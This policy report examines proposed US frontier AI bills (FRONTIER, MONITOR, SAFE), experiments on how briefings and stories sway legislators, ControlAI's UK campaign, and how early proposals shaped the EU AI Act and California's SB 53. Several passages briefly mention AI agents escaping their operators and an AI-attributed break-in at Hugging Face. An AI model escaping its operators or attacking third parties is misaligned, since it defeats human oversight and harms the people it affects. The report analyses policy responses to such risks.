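Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive, since it has no binding federal safety standards. The best reply to the objection about captured auditors was that CAISI, not the companies, would define acceptable risk. If Hashim and colleagues are right, the revised bill weakens that reply, because an auditor would still report what it found but would have no federal standard to hold the company to.

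MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official, although the June order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Under a written licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to show and who would decide. MONITOR combines private testing with government approval, so the official who signs the licence would depend heavily on the private verifier's work.

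SAFE is the most ambitious. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a rule that seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in. Khan had argued in June that such liability would give a framework's other obligations real consequences, but that turning the principle into a workable legal standard would be the hardest part.

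The bills differ most on automated AI research. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite *Politico*, the revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. SAFE would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposal, which falls between the two, could make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

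A limit on capability growth requires a way to measure it, and the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues tested gave many false alarms. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power that AI systems may use for research without a person's approval, would be easier to check. A fixed waiting period would also be easier to check, because it requires only a date and a decision about which models count. Leicht's warning applies to some extent here, as nobody yet knows which of these would matter most if AI systems did take over the research. SAFE partly avoids the problem by leaving the numbers to CAISI, much as Winter and Bullock would advise, but this also gives a small agency wide discretion over the industry.

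The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covered. Obernolte defended national uniformity as protection against a patchwork of rules. By December, none of the three proposals would have displaced stronger state laws, but this change lost the agreement behind the July bill. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision, so SAFE was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah.

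The Democrats who take control of Congress in January will not have the votes to legislate alone. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. For this reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

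### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues consider timing SAFE's biggest weakness. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in about July 2028. Eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of the draft.

A shorter deadline would not necessarily bring testing sooner. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the July bill gave the new office many duties to complete within 180 days but created the office in a single line. Officials would have had to hire staff, write rules and license verifiers at the same time. An agency in that position is likely to miss its deadlines or borrow its standards from the companies, which already have some. Eighteen months may be a realistic estimate for this work, which would support Winter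 and Bullock's assumption about lead times.

The sequence in which SAFE's powers would take effect is a bigger problem than the delay. The Commerce Secretary could halt models almost immediately, but the embedded evaluators and safety standards would come a year and a half later. Until then, an official could lawfully stop a product but would have little more evidence than the officials who restricted Fable 5 in June. The risk of a mistaken or politically motivated order would be greatest during that period.

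Congress could reduce the gap by funding the testers before it settles the rules they will apply. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment, and Congress could pass it without first agreeing on licensing, liability or state law. Even such modest legislation has moved slowly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the committee had approved eleven bills containing most of the June package and that none had reached the House floor.

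## Do briefings, stories and arguments change what legislators do?

Throughout 2026, advocates sent legislators memos, polls and letters and asked them for meetings, hoping to win sponsors and votes. It is hard to tell from outside whether this works, because legislators who agree to a meeting often sympathise already. Some political scientists have avoided this problem by running field experiments that send messages to randomly chosen legislators. The results suggest that information can change which bills legislators support, but that its effect depends heavily on who delivers it.

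### Stories and expert information

One of these experiments dealt with AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Each office received one of six emails at random. There were three types of email: a story, expert information with a fact sheet, and a control that only described the think tank. Each type had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match, and the other was about growing rivalry between the United States and China.

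The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the linked material or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control and expert information raised it by 28 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well among legislators of both parties.

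Both percentages are relative to the control group, so they can sound larger than they are. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a rate invented for illustration, a 34 percent increase would mean 67 offices and a 28 percent increase would mean 64. A click also shows only that somebody in the office, quite possibly an aide, was curious enough to look. It doesn't show how the legislator will vote, and people sometimes click on things they expect to disagree with.

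In their own account of the study, Schiff and Schiff report that offices in states without AI legislation were significantly more likely to engage, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach legislators early. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than those that meet for a month a year, so the legislators who most needed outside information were harder to reach.

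The agreement between parties may not have lasted. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan division entered AI policy after an apparently bipartisan start. The emails also did not cover loss of control or automated AI research. Any legislator can picture the victim of a wrongful arrest, but in 2021 advocates had no comparable story about AI agents escaping their operators. They now have one in the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has tested that story in the same way.

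Stories also seem to help on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The emails went to federal and state policymakers whom the researchers had identified as champions of the issue, so the trials are weaker evidence about legislators who have never thought about it.

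### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured legislators' support for bills actually before them, which is much closer to lawmaking. In 2015, he worked with a Veterans Caucus, an informal group of members interested in veterans' affairs, in an unnamed Southern state legislature. He chose 16 bills and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random for a briefing, then compared support for briefed and unbriefed bills.

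Zelizer told Grossmann in an interview (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, 2022) that he gave the briefings himself as the caucus's unpaid intern. Each legislator discussed the four bills for about 15 minutes and received a one-page report on each, which explained the problem, the cost and the change to existing law. Legislators were told that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and 74 attended in person.

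The design produced 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5 percent of those on which they had one, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimates the effect at 5.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.4. He describes this as an increase of more than 60 percent. He had to brief about 20 legislators on a bill to gain one additional cosponsor. At 15 minutes each, the 76 meetings took about 19 hours and produced roughly 15 extra cosponsorships.

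This is a better test than clicks because the bills were real, and a cosponsor's name goes on the public record, where voters, donors and opponents can find it. The bills also cost money, which gave legislators a reason to refuse. One would have let students in military officer training keep a state scholarship for longer, at a projected cost of more than $200,000 a year. Its aim was appealing, but it failed, probably because of the cost.

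Zelizer's hopes for a particular result could have affected how he gave the briefings, but not how he measured the outcome, because the legislature keeps the list of cosponsors.

Legislators seem to have learned something from the briefings that they did not pick up in floor debate. The briefings had almost the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on bills that never got there (5.2 points). If they had only reminded legislators that the bills existed, they should have had little effect on bills that reached the floor, where everyone learned of them anyway.

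Information could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings described it critically. Legislators who had heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it than the others, 93 percent of whom voted yes. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so the early criticism apparently still reduced support after the fix. The same could happen to a novel AI proposal introduced with a rough first draft. However, this is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the experiment, and the drop in cosponsorship was small enough to be due to chance.

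The briefings mostly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) concludes that better information increased polarisation, because likely supporters declared their support while unlikely ones did not change their positions. If AI briefings work the same way, they will lead more sympathetic legislators to declare their support publicly but will convert few opponents.

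A further experiment, on discussion between colleagues, had a different result. A bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. This raised both cosponsorship and votes for the bills, most among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Zelizer found that legislators normally support a bill less if it comes from the other party, even when they and the sponsor have similar views, and that discussion nearly removed this difference.

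Information also spread between legislators who shared an office suite. Zelizer combined the 2015 experiment with a second one from 2016 and estimated that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points for the legislator who received it and by 3.5 points for an unbriefed officemate. In the later interview, he put the indirect effect at about 60 percent of the direct one, lower than these figures imply. The indirect effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask colleagues for advice when they have to vote. Most frontier AI bills have not reached the floor.

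Zelizer warns against applying his estimates to contested subjects. Veterans' bills were popular and attracted little attention, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group. A member of Congress who hears from an AI safety group can expect to hear from the industry too. But few legislators know much about AI evaluation, so they have more to learn from a briefing.

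### Who delivers the information

Advocacy groups may be at a serious disadvantage because they are not legislative staff. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists supplied policy information to state legislators. None found that the lobbyists increased support.

The first experiment, run in the same Southern legislature in 2016, made the most direct comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to meet with a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there, and another 29 to meet with the caucus staffer. Both messengers gave the same information about veterans' bills in person, and both met most of their assigned legislators. After the researchers adjusted for which bills had been randomly assigned to each group, they found that the staffer raised support by about 4 percentage points and the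 advocate had no detectable effect.

The other three experiments were in a Northeastern state with a full-time legislature. Lobbyists for colleges sent research on education funding to around 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did, whether or not they received the research, and in the last experiment nobody in either group did. These are weaker tests, because a legislator can support a budget item without tweeting about it, and some recipients may never have opened the message.

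Camp and colleagues suggest that a nonpartisan staffer has more credibility than an outside advocate. That is plausible, but the 2016 experiment compared one staffer with one advocate, so the two people's personal manner could explain some of the difference. Other research they cite is mixed. A phone call from an interest group's staff did not win support for its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In another experiment, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their staff, but only when they took the staff to dinner.

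Lobbyists may also have more influence at an earlier stage, which these experiments could not detect. Legislators had largely settled the content of the bills by the time the researchers intervened. An outsider might do more by helping to draft a bill, suggesting an amendment or persuading a committee chair. The Institute for Progress had its plan for patching software ready before Mythos, and House members took it up in their May letter. This looks more like early influence than a successful appeal to undecided legislators, though a single case cannot show what the members would have written without the plan.

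AI policy advocates may therefore do better by informing people legislators already trust, such as committee staff and colleagues, than by approaching every office themselves. Leicht's suggestion to get well-informed people into government jobs fits this evidence. These experiments do not show how much credibility a departing company researcher like Coxon has, because such a person is neither a lobbyist nor a legislative staffer.

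Information about voters' opinions can change how legislators vote as well as what they cosponsor. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

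The Future of Life Institute's poll of Republican voters, published after Trump cancelled the May signing, was a weaker version of district polling. It showed what Republicans in general thought about testing AI models, but not what voters in a particular senator's state thought. District polling could also move a legislator away from the advocates' position, if local voters turn out to oppose it.

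### Does public debate lead Congress?

Some campaigns approach the public first and hope that legislators will follow. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff looked for evidence that they do in 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI, 1,477 messages from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff is the political scientist behind the email experiment, not the senator who introduced the MONITOR Act. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (social effects such as bias) and competition with other countries. He then compared how much attention each group paid to each frame from week to week.

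The table shows how many more messages members of Congress posted in weeks when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed.

| Frame | Extra messages from Congress per week | Increase over the weekly average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
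| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These figures compare messages from the same week, so they cannot show who spoke first. Schiff therefore used a second model that took into account the previous two weeks and press coverage. The pattern was much the same. Public attention to AI in general and to innovation came before attention in Congress, while Congress had no noticeable influence on the public. The public's earlier messages accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress discussed AI.

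Even the second model cannot establish that the public caused the change. A new product or a scandal could prompt both groups to post, and the public could post first because individuals do not need a press officer's approval. A company or an advocacy group could also have campaigned to both groups at once. Schiff acknowledges that outside events might explain some of the pattern.

His sample of the public is also unusual, because it consists of people who used the hashtag "#AI". They posted almost four times as many messages about innovation as about ethics. Members of Congress averaged only about two messages a week about ethics, which makes any public influence on those messages hard to detect. The estimated effect for ethics is more than half as large as the effect for innovation, so the data do not rule out public influence on what members say about ethics.

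Over the period, the share of Congress's AI messages that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half, while the share among the public rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Congress's growing interest in ethics apparently did not require mass public discussion. Legislators may have picked up the subject from researchers, advocacy groups or the press.

Schiff's result may be consistent with the email experiment, in which ethics and economics worked equally well, because legislators read emails in private but tweet in public. A legislator may read about wrongful arrests with interest and still prefer to talk to voters about jobs.

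### A campaign that starts with extinction

Unlike groups that start with cybersecurity, the nonprofit ControlAI tells legislators directly that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account by its policy adviser García Martínez, reports briefings of more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons and a similar share in the House of Lords. The rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose members do not vote on bills at Westminster.

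The campaign grew quickly. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. The number of lawmakers who publicly backed the campaign passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, according to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025). ControlAI's own *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea) lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 supporters in the UK. It also credits the organisation's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

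ControlAI had 100 supporters from 150 briefings, but this doesn't show that it persuaded two-thirds of the people it met. Individual parliamentarians decide who briefs them, as UK Parliament explained when it rejected a petition about AI briefings. Those who make time for a meeting about extinction are probably more worried about AI than those who don't reply.

ControlAI's published totals don't show how many of the 100 supporters its briefings persuaded. If 90 already agreed with the campaign beforehand, the briefings persuaded at most 10, but if none did, they might have persuaded all 100. Zelizer avoided this problem because everyone he approached agreed to take part and he discussed bills chosen at random.

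Some of ControlAI's self-reported figures are easier to check than others. It lists its supporters by name, so anyone can confirm that they exist and ask them what they meant. The number of briefings comes from its own records. Its claim to have led to the debates and hearings needs stronger evidence still, because members might have arranged them for other reasons, and a group that relies on donations benefits from taking credit.

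Legislators can also sign the same statement for different reasons. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. One member might sign because they fear extinction, while another might mainly want the government to keep its word. ControlAI has also prepared a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the Prime Minister's office, but drafting a bill doesn't require any legislator to vote for it.

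An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, is more favourable. It compares the campaign with eight others in the UK, on subjects including climate change and a referendum on EU membership. It estimates that ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentary supporters a year. Only two of the other campaigns matched that rate, and both had considerably more resources. The assessment recommends further funding, but it compares campaigns by how fast they recruited supporters, and a campaign can recruit quickly by finding people who already agree with it.

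More than 100 British lawmakers, including former ministers, have put their names to a campaign that focuses almost entirely on human extinction. Even if the briefings changed nobody's mind, this support is evidence that advocates can raise the subject directly. Those who begin with cybersecurity instead often do so because they expect legislators to avoid anyone who talks about extinction. The supporters are still a small minority, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and British politicians may face less pressure from AI companies than American ones do.

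### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A campaign that talks openly about extinction is more vulnerable to the objection that it distracts from people AI already harms. According to this argument, the public, journalists and legislators can attend to only so many problems, and dramatic stories about rogue superintelligence displace duller ones about biased hiring software or wrongful arrests. Companies may welcome the change of subject, because a rule about a future system costs them less today than a rule about a product they already sell.

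Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

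Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants started out much more worried about present harms than about existential risk, and they remained so. Their concern about present harms had plenty of room to fall, and with so many participants the researchers would probably have noticed a substantial drop. The experiments are good evidence that people don't simply exchange one worry for the other when they read a few headlines.

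The experiments are not evidence about how legislators spend their time. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on hiring software, and staff time and floor time are also limited. The experiments also did not measure the effect of months of newspaper stories about catastrophe, which could leave less space for investigations of present harm even if readers would still care about them.

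A better test of the objection would compare hearings, staff assignments and bills before and after a surge of interest in catastrophic risk. Schiff's data come slightly closer to this than a survey would, because they record what legislators talked about. Ethics and competition both grew as a share of congressional messages about AI between 2017 and 2019, so one could grow without the other shrinking. But a single message could count under both headings, tweets take almost no time, and none of his three frames was about catastrophe.

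The politics of 2026 only partly supports the objection. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which work on the harms of existing products, signed the September letter alongside groups concerned with catastrophe, so they presumably did not think it would hurt their own causes. Some requests serve both causes, since an independent auditor or a whistleblower with a protected channel can reveal discrimination as well as loss of control. Others compete for resources, as when an agency with a fixed budget must choose between investigating biased software and testing models for dangerous abilities.

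### From a cosponsor to a law

Zelizer's experiment shows that changing legislators' positions may not change the law. He briefed each legislator on a quarter of the bills, so an average of 19 legislators heard about each one. The briefings raised cosponsorship by 5 percentage points, or about one additional cosponsor per bill. Even if he had briefed all 99 members of the house on one bill, he could have expected only about five additional cosponsors. Five supporters might decide a close vote, but only six of the 16 bills reached the floor. Most of the others failed because of what they would cost.

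Legislators can learn from a briefing what a programme would achieve, but they still have to find the money for it. A briefing also has little effect if the people who control the agenda do not want a vote. In Congress, Speaker Johnson could keep a popular AI bill off the House floor, a Senate minority could filibuster it, and the president could veto it. Advocates may therefore achieve less by persuading twenty ordinary members than by persuading one committee chair, and no experiment here measured what it takes to persuade a chair.

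These experiments also could not easily have measured the effect on enactment. In the 2016 study, nine of the 16 veterans' bills became law, but every bill had some briefed and some unbriefed legislators, so the researchers had no bills without briefings for comparison. To test enactment, they would need to choose whole bills at random, as the first-term caucus did for its discussions, and they would need many bills. Congress considers only a few serious frontier AI bills at a time, so evidence on whether early advocacy affects what becomes law must come mainly from the histories of individual bills.

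## Have early AI proposals shaped later AI law?

A law that resembles an earlier proposal may owe something to it, or its drafters may have reached the same idea separately. Researchers try to tell these apart by process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking each step that the claim implies against documents and dates. If an early proposal shaped a later AI law, the record should show four things:

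- The idea is older than the shock that people credit with the law.
- Identifiable people carried it from one stage to the next.
- Its wording or structure reappears in the later text.
- Rival explanations fit the record less well.

The fact that a proposal came before a law is weak evidence that it shaped the law, because somebody has suggested almost every policy at some point. An unusual detail that appears in both is better evidence, since two drafters seldom invent the same one independently. Many accounts of what influenced a law come from people with a stake in the matter. Advocates benefit from claiming credit for the law, and campaigners against corporate lobbying benefit from finding that lobbyists weakened it.

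### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal adapted its system for checking AI products from EU product safety law, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A developer's duties depended on what its system was for, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict requirements but a spam filter would not. A model that could do both, along with many other tasks, did not clearly fit into this scheme.

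The Future of Life Institute pointed out this gap in the public consultation of August 2021, about 15 months before the release of ChatGPT, according to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk is not a neutral source, since he runs the Institute's European policy work and helped to shape the provisions, but others can check much of his account against successive drafts of the Act.

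| Date | Text | What developers of general-purpose AI would owe |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No duties specific to them |
| November 2021 | Compromise text from Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states | A separate article, but little or nothing unless someone gave the system a particular purpose |
| May 2022 | French proposal in the Council | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a risk management system |
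| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some duties for systems that others might put to high-risk uses, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all "foundation models", whatever their risk category |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Documentation and copyright duties for most developers, with testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most capable models |

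Uuk calls the Slovenian text the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) likewise traces the subject's first appearance in the Council's drafts to Slovenia's new Article 52a. But the drafts came close to exempting these systems. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a recital from an early compromise text under which such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Because duties depended on the intended purpose, most developers of general-purpose systems would have avoided them, which was the opposite of what the Institute had sought when it raised the subject.

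France reversed this when it took over the Council's chair. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the French proposal under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and mentioned that the Institute had just held a workshop on the subject for EU parliamentary assistants. The workshop is poor evidence of influence on France, because those assistants work for the Parliament and the French text came from the Council. French officials could have borrowed the idea from the Institute's arguments in *Wired* or in the consultation, but the existence of those arguments does not show that they did.

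In the newsletter, the Institute also used a present harm to argue for preparing for later ones. It cited the racial and gender bias of large models, then argued that the new duties would reduce current risks and encourage a culture of safety "as these systems grow increasingly powerful". This was four years before Mythos, and American groups later used cybersecurity in the same way.

### How much did ChatGPT explain?

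The main rival explanation is that ChatGPT frightened legislators into action. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the original proposal, gave this account to a Swiss newspaper, as relayed in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* He said the Council was a week from finalising its position when ChatGPT appeared. With elections due in 2024, lawmakers felt enormous time pressure and added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate one. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* also says that the popularity of these systems started the debate over whether they needed specific laws.

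Mazzini's own timing counts against part of this, because a position that was a week from completion when ChatGPT appeared already dealt with general-purpose systems. Before ChatGPT's release, the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, had proposed that such systems should meet all the requirements for high-risk AI if people might use them in high-risk ways, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Institute had also hosted a civil society letter on the subject in October 2022, the month before the release (Future of Life Institute's *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022)).

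But the Council had agreed on less than Uuk's account suggests, leaving the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply. This is why Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, could complain in its February 2023 report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that the Council and Parliament had both postponed the question. Early work had put general-purpose AI into the bill, and ChatGPT is probably why legislators then gave it so much attention and its own section.

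The Future of Life Institute is also part of the rival explanation. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Silicon Continent counts the letter among the causes of the alarm. By then, others also wanted the bill to cover general-purpose AI. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a policy brief by researchers known mainly for work on present harms, with more than 50 other signatories. People who disagreed about catastrophic risk wanted the same change to the bill, which makes it harder to credit any one group.

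### How governments cut the duties back

Parliament's text of June 2023 was the high point for supporters of strict rules. The following month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) set out requests for the final negotiations, including third-party conformity assessments. But the negotiations moved away from strict rules, and on 10 November they stalled because France, Germany and Italy refused binding rules for foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the plan these three countries rejected already limited the stricter duties to "high-impact" models, which would have undergone adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards.

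Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the three governments' resistance largely to two young European companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said "we need more regulation" as a French minister in 2022. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and the German government adopted the company's argument that the law should regulate applications, not models. After a dinner with President Macron, the head of another French start-up wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next.

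Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, reached a similar conclusion by process tracing. He finds that EU legislators resisted heavy lobbying from American companies until June 2023, then gave way once European start-ups lobbied through their own governments. Officials found the start-ups more credible, and their appeal to European technological independence matched what many officials already believed. This is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, but the sequence of events it describes fits the dates of the drafts and meetings. The start-ups may not have changed many minds, though. Germany's economy ministry was already looking for a more visible role in AI in April 2023, so it may have needed little persuading to protect a national champion.

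The final agreement kept the principle that developers have duties however their models are used, but dropped most of what Parliament had added, including checks on fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, report serious incidents, and protect against theft and intrusion. At the time, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that GPT-4 was the only system above the computing threshold for these stricter duties. The compromise has turned out broader than it looked, because by 2026 many ordinary new models were approaching or passing that threshold.

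There is strong evidence that duties for general-purpose AI entered the bill before ChatGPT, and moderate evidence that the Future of Life Institute helped put them there. The evidence is weak on whether the final law would have lacked them without the Institute, because many others were demanding them by 2023. There is also good evidence that companies reduced the law's requirements.

The duties are now law and have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office employs more than 125 people and that over 20 companies have signed its code of practice, the usual way of showing compliance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It is too early to tell whether the rules have made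 any model safer, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

Lobbying continued after the Act became law. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim technology companies weakened the code of practice. The two groups also blame industry for the Commission's decision to reopen the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The resulting law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were in the original 2021 proposal, until December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose AI, which officials added later and under more pressure, therefore took effect first.

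### From ethics statements to a federal reporting rule

Early US federal AI policy often discussed ethics but set few rules. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 AI strategy documents that the federal government published or selected between 2016 and 2020. It found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful at getting ethics into official language, but most of the specific proposals still concerned research funding, the technical workforce, access to data and military competition.

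Of the 63 documents, 46 mention the public, but only 24 propose public engagement as a policy. Proposals for consulting experts often named the people, the institution and the timetable. The policy proposals addressed privacy better than inequality, perhaps because engineers could offer a technical remedy for privacy problems. Schiff suggests that officials also avoided ideas outside American political values, and that each agency reduced ethics to problems it already handled, such as vehicle safety.

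Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, came up fewer than 63 times in all the documents together, too seldom for Schiff to include it in his analysis. The exact counts deserve some caution because he coded the documents alone and looked almost entirely at executive agencies, but the overall pattern is clear. By 2020 the ethics campaign had gained attention, the first of the five outcomes, and had made limited progress on the second, proposed text. Preparation for much more capable systems had barely gained attention.

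In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The White House said in January 2024 that the department had begun using this authority. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

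President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report after less than 15 months. He could do this without a vote because Congress had not written the duty into law.

The AI Safety Institute, which tested models, lasted longer. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there "to talk about AI Safety", a remark quoted by Jacobson and colleagues. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI that June, dropping the word "safety". But the testing continued, and by 2026 CAISI had agreements with five companies. After Mythos appeared, Executive Order 14409 made voluntary testing before release a presidential policy again.

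The first testing agreements were about 20 months old when Mythos made such testing urgent, and an organisation with staff and contracts was already in place to continue the work. The texts of the two orders provide much weaker evidence of influence. The 2023 order imposed a duty that depended on computing power, while the 2026 order offers a voluntary process based on models' hacking skill, and the NSA, not CAISI, decides which models are covered. Mythos and the security agencies' interest in such a model could have led to the 2026 order even if Biden had never signed the 2023 one.

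There is moderate evidence that creating a testing body early helped government testing continue through a change of president, but only weak evidence that the 2023 order shaped the 2026 one. Testing has been voluntary. Federal law briefly required reporting but no longer does.

Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and California's legislators repeated that clumsy phrase in two bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, used the same figure. No scientific finding makes that number special, so its reappearance is good evidence of borrowing.

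### California's veto and what followed it

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and California's legislature passed it that August. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan for catastrophic harm, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

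Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside risk assessments. Wiener then expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to include much of this. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | What became of it by December 2026 |
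|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required, as a published framework | Persisted. New York requires one too. |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Persisted. Connecticut has also adopted it. |
| Public computing cluster for researchers (CalCompute) | Yes | Yes, at the planning stage | Persisted |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases | Weakened in California. New York chose 72 hours. |
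| Fines | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | Vanished in California, then returned in Illinois from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | No | Vanished in California. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would require it. |
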